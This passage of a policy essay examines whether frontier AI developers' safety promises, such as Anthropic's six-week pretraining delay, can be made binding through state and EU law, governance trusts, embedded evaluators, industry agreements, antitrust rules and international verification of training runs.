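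Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic gave up a lot by making these choices and doesn't think any of them was a "nefarious" scheme. But he thinks other legitimate considerations, some not obvious to the public, left it little choice in several cases. If so, those cases reveal less about how it would behave when free to choose. Amodei himself noted that people could find an ulterior motive for each decision. Ulterior motives are less likely to explain all nine, so the list is decent evidence that Anthropic's leaders care about safety. It doesn't show how they would choose between safety and staying at the frontier, because Amodei, in his reply, treats staying there as part of how Anthropic makes AI safer.

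### Six weeks

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. The paragraph quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) gives the main reasons as better security for the model's weights and better alignment. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay, and that Anthropic would extend it if the company wasn't satisfied with its progress by January.

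Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead of OpenAI, a six-week delay would use up nearly half its lead. But it wouldn't lose the whole six weeks if its researchers and computers had other useful work to do. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent the time refining them anyway. Anthropic also kept selling its current products, as Rojas (2026) notes in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, so it didn't immediately lose any revenue.

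The delay also came when progress was very fast. METR had estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as quickly as a year before, according to ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) and the wire story it published later that month. If Anthropic kept up that pace for a year but made no progress during a six-week break, its models would still improve about 1.8 times as much as in a year at the old pace.

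Moving staff may be a larger sacrifice for Anthropic. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the company had already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security and related work indefinitely, and was now moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, from the teams that build its models. These people can't easily do both jobs, and the loss continues after January. But their new work could still help the business, because customers want models that are secure and follow instructions.

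Anthropic also said it would try waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to help develop the next one. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days for significantly more powerful models. The wait Anthropic would try alone is therefore about a sixth to a quarter of the one it might accept if every developer had to wait. Developers rarely give figures for both. But the shorter wait is only an experiment, and Anthropic may want to try it briefly first for practical as well as competitive reasons.

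No earlier public promise clearly required the delay. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had "recently decided" to demand a higher standard before training the next generation of models, so the company set the standard and found that it fell short at about the same time. Anthropic had announced on 10 November that it had met its threshold for automated AI research, which might have triggered its written promises to delay, but the paragraph announcing the delay doesn't mention them. A statement that its policy required the delay would have been much better evidence that the policy could constrain the company.

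Anthropic may also have had other motives for the delay. It had sold shares to the public eleven days earlier, and people who worry about AI safety were criticizing it heavily. Nolan reports that more than 100 protesters gathered outside its offices on the day the shares began trading, and that a coalition had just declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. The delay was also due to end around the time a new Congress met, which made another commenter suspicious. And OpenAI had lost time that autumn, so Anthropic may have had less to fear from waiting. None of this shows that Amodei's stated reasons were false, since a company might delay for safety and also be glad to have an answer for its critics.

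A fake delay would be risky because many employees would know what the company was really training, and one commenter expected somebody to blow the whistle. Another thought Anthropic wouldn't sacrifice its reputation for such a small advantage unless it was "potentially in the endgame", less than a few months from superintelligence. If that is right, people can trust this delay fairly well and still have doubts about one that Anthropic announces when much more is at stake.

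### Why did the shares rise?

Investors seemed to like the news. Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent when the market opened that morning. They closed up 15.9 percent at $106.45, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

This could mean that caution is good for business. Customers might prefer a developer that secures its models properly, and investors might expect fewer accidents and lawsuits. Investors might also think the delay will help Anthropic influence the laws Amodei was proposing. In that case, a promise to delay would need a smaller penalty to back it.

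A rise in the share price would also make the delay a weaker signal. If a company's shares go up when it announces a short delay, a careless company has a reason to announce one too. Amodei called the delay a sacrifice, and a rise in the shares makes it harder to see who made that sacrifice. Still, Anthropic could fall behind its rivals even while its shareholders were doing well, because the delay might lose it some technical ground in January that investors weren't thinking about in November.

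The rise may have had little to do with the delay. Rumours had spread that weekend that Anthropic had used AI to make a major advance in breaking encryption. The Record later reported that the company had published four cryptography papers that Monday, including one that described a new attack. Investors could have bought the shares because Anthropic's models looked more powerful, or because they took the delay as a hint that the next model would be extraordinary. The shares had also been trading for less than two weeks, and newly listed shares can move a lot for no clear reason.

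One day's trading can't separate these explanations. A better test would compare how several developers' share prices change after delays of different lengths, on days with no other news. For now, the rise mainly shows that investors didn't punish Anthropic for a six-week delay. They might react differently to a six-month delay, particularly if OpenAI released a better model in the meantime.

### Willing now, bound later?

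The table compares the main cases in which developers gave something up.

| What the developer did | What it cost | Did an earlier published rule require it? | Was a rival close? | Other possible motives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic adds stricter safeguards, May 2025 | Engineering work and blocked requests, but no delay | Yes | Yes | Avoiding blame for misuse |
| Anthropic delays Mythos, February to June 2026 | Part of a lead of several months | Apparently not | Several months behind | Avoiding attacks with its own product |
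| Anthropic refuses military uses, February 2026 | A major customer | Not its safety framework | Others could take the work | Opinion among staff and customers |
| Both companies pause some training, summer 2026 | Weeks of some training | None known | Yes, but it was also pausing | Fixing faults and avoiding liability |
| OpenAI pauses frontier training, September 2026 | About eleven days | Unclear | Yes | Fixing faults and avoiding liability |
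| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | A finished model and a planned release | Apparently not | Yes | Avoiding a bad product |
| Anthropic delays its next training run, November 2026 | At least six weeks, though other work continued | Not clearly | Yes | Answering critics and reassuring regulators |

Together, these cases are fairly strong evidence that both companies are willing to lose some time and money for safety. Competition does not always override safety, since both companies stopped some of their most important work in 2026, each knowing that the other was close.

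But outsiders have not yet seen a developer stop work for months, with a rival close behind, because an earlier promise left it no choice. In the table, Anthropic's 2025 safeguards followed from a published rule but didn't force it to stop. The later pauses did stop work, but the companies mostly decided on them at the time.

The short delays are only weak evidence that Anthropic would accept longer ones. Suppose an outsider thinks the longest delay Anthropic would accept is equally likely to be anything from zero to 52 weeks. That gives a 50 percent chance that it would accept 26 weeks. Anthropic's six-week delay rules out only limits below six weeks, so the chance rises to 26 out of 46, or about 57 percent. If the outsider also suspects that the six weeks did Anthropic very little harm, the chance should rise even less.

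A developer can also end a voluntary delay whenever it chooses. Anthropic will decide in January whether its security and alignment are good enough, and Amodei has promised to wait longer if the company itself isn't satisfied. If it isn't, and OpenAI has just released a stronger model, Anthropic's decision will be better evidence of whether its commitments bind than anything it did in 2026. But outsiders would need to know what standard Anthropic had set for itself to tell whether it had met that standard or lowered it.

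## What outside a developer could make its promise hold?

When Anthropic decides in January whether its security and alignment are good enough to resume training, no outsider will clearly have the power to make it wait longer. Governments, owners, inspectors or rivals might gain that power. How much it would help depends on whether anyone can see a breach, who would punish it, how severe the punishment would be, and who can rewrite the promise.

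### Laws that enforce a company's own words

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, already makes some safety promises enforceable. Its strictest requirements apply to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These companies must publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also publish a report with each new frontier model, tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, and regularly send the state summaries of the dangers they see in using their models internally. The law protects employees who report serious dangers, and they are probably the most likely to notice a breach.

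New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and works in much the same way, with a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. The version legislators first passed would also have banned the release of any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the ban and cut the maximum fine from $30 million to $3 million.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce severe risks. A code of practice from July 2025 gives them one way to comply. A company that signs the code's safety chapter must decide in advance how much risk it will accept, and must not go ahead with development or release if the risk exceeds that limit. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed, but Meta refused. This arrangement comes closest to a legal duty to stop, although the company still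 proposes the limit.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU code and AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide yearly turnover, or €15 million if that is more |
| Who can act | The state attorney general | The state attorney general | The European Commission |
| If the company changes its framework | It publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days | Much the same | It tells the EU's AI Office what changed and why |
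| Can the regulator order a model off the market? | No | No | Yes, within the EU |

A company with $50 billion in yearly revenue could face a fine of $1.5 billion in Europe, but only $1 million per violation in California. If a six-month delay would cost it $2 billion, neither fine alone would outweigh that loss, and California's would hardly matter. A lawsuit might still do more damage than the fine, because it would publicly establish that the company had broken its word. It could also help other people sue. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that a class action against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack already cites California's act.

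None of these laws prevents a developer from weakening its framework. In February 2026, nearly two months after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic replaced its promise to pause, and the act required only that it publish the new version and explain the change. A developer can also keep its best-known promises out of the document that the law enforces. Anthropic and OpenAI each publish a separate framework for legal purposes, and Nathan Calvin complained that Anthropic's was weaker than its other framework.

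A waiting period before changes to a safety framework take effect would help, like the two years that Kydland and Prescott suggested for changes in economic policy. Two years is a long time in AI, but even a six-month wait would have stopped Anthropic from narrowing its security standard days before the standard applied. Regulators could exempt changes that clearly made a framework stricter.

Enforcing promises that companies write themselves may also reward vague ones. Suppose one developer promises not to release a model until expert attackers have failed to break its safeguards for 100 hours, while another promises "appropriate testing". Both release after 60 hours. The attorney general has an easy case against the first developer and almost none against the second, so any company lawyer would recommend the second promise. Zhu found that when developers made significant changes, they mostly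 weakened, removed or relocated commitments. This is consistent with the worry, but many of the changes came before the laws, so something else must have caused those.

SB 53 partly limits the problem. It requires a company's framework to cover a list of subjects, including the company's thresholds for dangerous capabilities and its protection of model weights, and it prohibits the company from making materially misleading statements about them. But a company can cover every subject without committing to much. Only a minimum standard written by someone else would fully solve the problem. Anthropic has made a similar point about state laws it supported, writing that "transparency alone is no longer sufficient".

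### Could the owners hold it back?

Shareholders usually want a company to make money, so Anthropic has given its ordinary shareholders very little power. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board, and its trustees are not allowed to own Anthropic shares directly. *Fortune* reported in October 2026 that the seven co-founders hold, through a company they own, a single share with 50.1 percent of the vote on almost everything else. The founders lose this control if the number of them in that company stays below three for 90 days.

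Anthropic's founders have each pledged to give away 80 percent of their shares, and can do so without losing their vote. They would then gain only a fifth as much when the share price rises, so they would have less financial reason to race. If Anthropic's leaders wanted to stop for six months, shareholders couldn't vote them out.

Shareholders couldn't make Anthropic stop either, so only the Trust could discipline leaders who wanted to continue. It is well placed to do so in some ways, since the trustees can learn things that the public can't, must approve a Risk Report when rivals' models were a major reason for going ahead, and could eventually replace the directors who appoint the chief executive. But removing a board may be too severe a punishment for a trustee to use over one missing safeguard.

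The Trust's powers have no end date, but *Fortune* reports that they can be amended. Similarly, the bet made by Schelling's house buyer did not bind him if the seller could pay the third party to release him. The structure also protects Anthropic better against greed than against the race argument. A trustee with no shares may still believe the world is safer with Anthropic in front, and would then approve the decision the Trust is supposed to check.

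### An inspector with a desk

Embedded evaluators, who work inside a developer without belonging to it, could see whether it has halted training, which outsiders normally can't. In September 2026 Amodei proposed giving them ongoing access like an employee's, so that they could check whether the company was following its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and examine its training process as well as its finished models. They would have offices, access badges and company laptops, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Anthropic committed to this unilaterally, and OpenAI promised to follow. Both companies had evaluators in place by the end of November.

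An evaluator with this access could find out whether Anthropic had postponed its next training run, and whether the standard it applied in January was the one it had set in November. Both are among the hardest things for the public to check.

But evaluators can't stop a training run. They can only make an existing penalty more effective by detecting more breaches. Suppose a developer would lose 50 by stopping as promised and 100 if it were caught breaking its promise. If outsiders catch one breach in five, the expected penalty is 20, less than the loss from stopping, so the developer breaks its promise. If evaluators raise the detection rate to four in five, the expected penalty is 80 and the developer keeps its promise. If it would lose only 30 by getting caught, it breaks its promise even when evaluators catch every breach.

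In *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology says that outside evaluators can't change how companies behave without other tools. The missing tools include agreed ways of measuring danger, a way to tell outsiders about a failed check, and a duty to fix what the evaluators find. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House proposal that OpenAI supports, would at least require outside evaluators.

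Karpf thinks voluntary evaluators will fail for a more basic reason. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but the government requires banks to accept those supervisors and can impose enormous fines. Karpf also asks who will pay the evaluators. If Anthropic pays them as well as its own staff, they depend on the company they are judging, and if they earn a fifth as much, they will eventually apply for jobs there. He compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books, and cites another critic's view that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has.

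METR's record is somewhat better than this suggests. It published a less convenient view of Anthropic's July models than the company's own, but Anthropic's redactions limited what it could share, so even an honest evaluator can depend on the company's permission to speak. Funding evaluators through a levy on all frontier developers, and having an outside body assign them, would weaken their financial tie to the companies they evaluate. Giving evaluators a right to report breaches directly to a regulator would matter even more.

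### September's agreement, and what followed

Rival developers see each other more closely than anyone except evaluators does, and they have the strongest interest in whether a promise is real. Fortune (2026) reported in July that more than 1,200 people at the leading companies, including Amodei and Pachocki, had signed a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing development if that became necessary.

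*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the leaders of four companies endorsed a slower pace within about nine hours on 12 September. Amodei published his essay at 10 a.m. An hour later Elon Musk, who had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown, wrote that "Dario is right". Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m., and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said at 7 p.m. that the direction was correct but the details needed work.

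Amodei's plan had three steps. Embedded evaluators came first because nobody could verify a promise about pace without them. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Companies could keep training models under this plan, but he wanted them to take enough time to make each one safe and to let outsiders confirm that they had.

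If developers are in an assurance game, even a public endorsement can help, because each becomes a little more confident that the others would hold back. But nobody had named a speed or a date, so nobody could break the agreement. David Sacks, a former Trump official, challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. He said that if they didn't, people would know their endorsement had been a bid for regulatory capture, or control over their own regulator. Altman had at least announced one costly step, telling *Fortune* that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public that year because it had too much safety work to do.

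The White House Accord followed on 29 September. Duball reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a four-point plan covering internal controls, staff with enough authority to keep models from breaking into other systems, outside audits, and an independent board committee to review progress. Basu (2026) summed up the terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." None of the four points limits how fast a company may develop AI.

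The Accord now has deadlines. The companies are to hire outside auditors by 31 December, with dates in January for setting control standards and for board reviews, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. Anyone will be able to see whether a company has hired an auditor, but it will be harder to tell whether the audit is any good, especially since the auditors may be hired before the standards are set.

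President Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but nobody announced a penalty for breaking it. When he listed the agencies that could deal with misuse of frontier models, he left out the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which normally acts against companies that deceive the public. The FTC could treat a broken safety promise as a deceptive practice without any new AI law. Karpf reports that Lina Khan, a former FTC chair, thinks the agency could be much more aggressive with the industry.

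The standards body that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed could be stronger. Rubio-Licht traces the talks to an essay Hassabis wrote in July, proposing an American body that would test advanced models before release. He based the idea on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which polices American stockbrokers. Brokers fund it, but most can't trade with the public unless they join. It can fine or expel them, and a federal agency oversees it. An AI body that was funded the same way but lacked these other features would be much weaker. Musk has suggested that companies simply test each other's models, including those of three or four Chinese developers. Rivals would look hard for faults, but they would also have a reason to exaggerate them.

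### Chemicals and nuclear power

Other industries have tried to regulate themselves after a disaster. In 1984 a gas leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and American chemical companies feared what the public and Congress would do next. Their trade association launched Responsible Care, a programme whose members promised to follow codes on pollution, safety and dealings with the public. In the programme's early years, the association didn't require outside inspections or expel companies that ignored the codes.

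Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), using records of toxic emissions from American chemical plants between 1987 and 1996. They compared each plant with others of a similar size in the same line of business. The companies that joined tended to be dirtier than those that stayed out, and they did not improve faster afterwards. By some estimates, they improved more slowly. King and Lenox concluded that an industry will find it hard to regulate itself without explicit penalties.

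Membership was worth most to the companies with the worst reputations, and it didn't require them to change much, so the public could learn little from it about how clean a member was. The Accord could have the same weakness, because all six companies can say they have signed it, including any that would never delay a model.

American nuclear operators did better with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which they set up in 1979, months after the accident at Three Mile Island. Its teams, which include engineers from other operators, inspect and grade each plant roughly every two years. Chief executives see how their plants compare at private meetings, where a bad grade embarrasses them in front of peers whose opinion matters to them. The industry's mutual insurer also requires INPO membership and charges higher premiums for plants with worse grades.

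Even INPO, whose inspectors were private, needed the backing of a government regulator that could close a plant. Joseph Rees describes in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) how INPO criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without much effect. In 1987 the federal regulator shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then pressed the owner's board for changes, and the company's top executives left.

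A catastrophe caused by one AI company would probably bring strict laws for the rest, much as an accident at any nuclear plant could have turned the public against all nuclear operators. But most nuclear operators in 1979 sold electricity in their own regions and didn't compete for customers, so one that closed a reactor for repairs didn't lose business to its neighbour. An AI developer that fails a peer inspection may lose customers to the company that sent the inspectors. Peer inspection would therefore need protection for trade secrets and a neutral body to make the final decision.

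Insurance may be easier to copy. If the law required developers to insure against the harm their models could cause, an insurer would have its own money at stake and could charge developers with weak safeguards more. But insurers have no record of AI catastrophes from which to calculate a premium, and no private insurer could pay for the worst ones.

### The law against slowing down together

Competitors that agree to sell less usually break American antitrust law, whatever their reasons. Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. But they condemn some kinds without considering any justification, and an agreement to limit output is a standard example. Felstead (2026) points out in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a joint pause is, in form,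 an agreement by competitors to stop developing and releasing products.

The legal risk depends on how the companies arrange the pause. *Coordinated Pausing*, by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, describes a scheme with four versions. Developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer stops work on it and tells the others, who stop work on similar models. The developers investigate the danger and resume work once they have met agreed safety thresholds.

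| Version | What makes a developer pause | Antitrust risk, in Felstead's analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Its own decision, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Collective | An agreement among the developers | High; a court might condemn it outright |
| Shared auditor | A contract with an auditor that tests every developer's models | Easier to defend, but one company's failure still limits another's output |
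| Legal | A statute | Largely gone, since obeying a law is not a conspiracy |

Schelling would have told the companies to commit themselves, notify each other, verify compliance and punish anyone who cheated. Felstead observes that the same steps would also prove an illegal agreement in court. A private pause therefore becomes legally riskier as the companies make it more binding.

AI developers that agreed to limit competition with each other could not be sure that a court would accept safety as an excuse. In the 1970s an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks a judge might be more lenient with AI developers, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who never bought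 anything from them. But finding out would take years of litigation, which a company's lawyers would first have to recommend.

The first lawsuit came within a week of the September endorsements. Four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They argue that the companies agreed on 12 September to slow down, which would make the subscriptions less valuable. The claim looks hard to prove, because saying in public that everyone should go slower is different from agreeing how much slower each company will go. The plaintiffs don't object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for rules, according to AP's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

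Damages could be large if such a case succeeded. Suppose 50 million people each pay $20 a month, and a court finds that a six-month joint pause made their subscriptions 5 percent less valuable. The loss would be $300 million, which American antitrust law would triple to $900 million. Under California law, a developer that broke its own safety framework would pay at most $1 million per violation. On these figures, companies that paused together would face a far larger penalty than a company that broke its framework by not pausing.

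Amodei asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Companies later approached Congress and regulators about a broad antitrust exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson had already said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want an exemption and new regulations at the same time, because both could protect them from new competitors. He was giving his personal opinion, according to *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026). Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

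The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reports that hardly anyone on a panel of antitrust specialists wanted Congress to write an exemption from antitrust law, but many thought guidance from the agencies would be useful. A company can already describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask whether the department would sue. One panellist noted that industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

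Competition law gives developers a good reason not to have agreed to a binding joint pause, but they can't use it to justify much else. A developer can slow down alone, publish its safety research and give outside evaluators access without anyone's permission. Altman made a similar point in September, when he wrote that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption or a new law. The companies could also ask a legislature to impose a conditional pause, which would be much safer legally than agreeing to one among themselves.

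### Who should set the pace?

Karpf thinks Amodei's ideas sound attractive in the abstract, but objects to letting developers design their own regulation. In his view, Amodei supports rules that give Anthropic an advantage, such as requiring every company to run tests that Anthropic already runs, and would revise the plan whenever it hindered Anthropic. Karpf grants that Amodei is probably sincere but expects commercial ambition to outweigh Amodei's concerns, noting that Amodei was not worried enough to delay selling shares.

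Amodei's November essay partly answers Karpf, though it does not address him. It asks for legislation built on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing the frontier. Parekh (2026) describes what these would involve in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*. Companies would have to assess a model when they started training it or using it internally, instead of waiting until release. Government agencies, or testers they licensed, would test frontier models, and the government could block a release or a training run. To pace the frontier, a qualified agency would hold back models that reached dangerous capabilities without matching safeguards. Complying with the rules would not protect a company from lawsuits.

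Parekh calls this close to a licence to train. If Congress passed such a law, Anthropic could no longer weaken its promise to stop by publishing a new version, and its evaluators would report to somebody with power over the company. On the same day, OpenAI's leaders published an essay calling for shared limits on how capable AI becomes, but Parekh notes that they named no role for government and no means of enforcement.

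Capability thresholds would also affect the leading company first, because the first developer to reach one would have to wait for safeguards while the others caught up. That makes it harder to argue that the plan only helps Anthropic. But a large company can afford tests and lawyers whose cost might ruin a small one, so Ferguson's worry about barriers to entry applies here too.

The details of developers' legislative proposals also deserve scrutiny. Amodei now wants a federal law to be mostly a minimum, with states free to go further, although the Anthropic draft that leaked in October would have overridden parts of state law. *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) examines OpenAI's proposal to write recent and pending state laws into federal law. Legislators can use what developers know about their models without letting developers choose the thresholds. Karpf's objection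 is a good one against voluntary oversight, but it is weaker against a law that lets an agency overrule the company that suggested it.

Such a law is still a proposal. Democrats take control of Congress in January, but a bill would need the signature of a president who has opposed federal AI legislation.

### When the rival is abroad

An American law could stop American developers from using each other, their closest rivals, as an excuse to race, but it couldn't bind a developer in China. In September Amodei wrote that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over authoritarian states, because projects that hadn't slowed would otherwise overtake them.

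The American lead over Chinese developers limits how long a national law could slow American companies without losing them first place. Suppose American companies would reach a critical level of AI capability in 12 months at full speed, and Chinese developers are 8 months behind. The Americans could then take up to 20 months and still be first. If China stole a model's weights and closed half the gap, the Americans would have only 16 months. Better security would let the United States slow down for longer, so in this case the race argument supports a safeguard.

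Amodei's limit has the same form as Anthropic's own promise to delay a highly capable model only while the company had a significant lead. Anthropic argues similarly about states in a paper on American and Chinese AI in 2028, saying that democracies must stay ahead because the leading countries will shape the rules. National rules therefore move part of the race argument from companies to governments. The remaining problem is smaller, because America's lead over China is longer than one American company's lead over another, and there are fewer governments than companies to persuade.

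Governments can also do things that companies can't, such as restricting chip exports, using spies and satellites to watch the other side, and offering concessions on trade or defence in return for restraint. But no court can force the United States or China to keep an agreement, so each would have to punish the other's breach itself, most likely by racing.

The easiest agreement, in Amodei's view, would ban a few obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons. Both governments have good reason to keep that promise even if neither can see everything the other does. An agreement that each country test its models before release, perhaps through a global standards body, would be harder to reach. A speed limit on AI that improves itself would be the hardest. Amodei compares this to the Cold War treaties that limited the number of missiles while leaving each side with a deterrent.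 A speed limit would be harder to verify than those treaties, because satellite images that show missile silos can't show how quickly an AI system is improving its successor.

To verify a limit on large training runs, inspectors would first need to know where the chips were. Only a few companies can make the most advanced ones, and a big data centre uses so much electricity that it is hard to hide. The inspectors would then need to know what the chips were doing. Yonadav Shavit proposed one method in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were training, and the developer would have to provide a record of the whole run that accounted for those snapshots. Inspectors could then repeat small parts of the training to check that the record was genuine.

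Inspectors could check a random sample of chips instead of every one. If a country used 2 percent of its chips for a forbidden training run, inspectors who examined 100 at random would have about an 87 percent chance of finding at least one of them. Sampling works only for chips the inspectors know about, and it wouldn't reveal a new method that let a country train the same model with a tenth of the computing power. The inspections might also expose trade or military secrets.

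Felstead reports that, according to Anthropic, a credible pause would require several well-funded developers in more than one country to stop under the same conditions and check that the others had stopped. They would also need to agree in advance on what triggers the pause, what ends it and who decides disputes. The United States and China have taken only a small step towards this. In September the White House announced plans for a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which could prevent a misunderstanding but wouldn't provide any verification.

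The Toda Peace Institute doubts that a coalition of democracies should lead the work. It wants a United Nations process on verifying frontier AI, with a central role for the countries most exposed to biological and cyber attacks. It also wants a body, independent of any one coalition, that could restrict the most dangerous systems. Countries that would suffer from an accident have a strong claim to help write the rules. But a UN body could restrict American or Chinese models only if those two governments allowed it.

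Until there is such an agreement, an American law that requires developers to stop will probably need an escape clause in case China is about to take the lead. Somebody would then have to judge how large the lead is. The developers know most about their own models and have studied their competitors closely, but a developer that wants to resume training would gain by telling the government that China is close.
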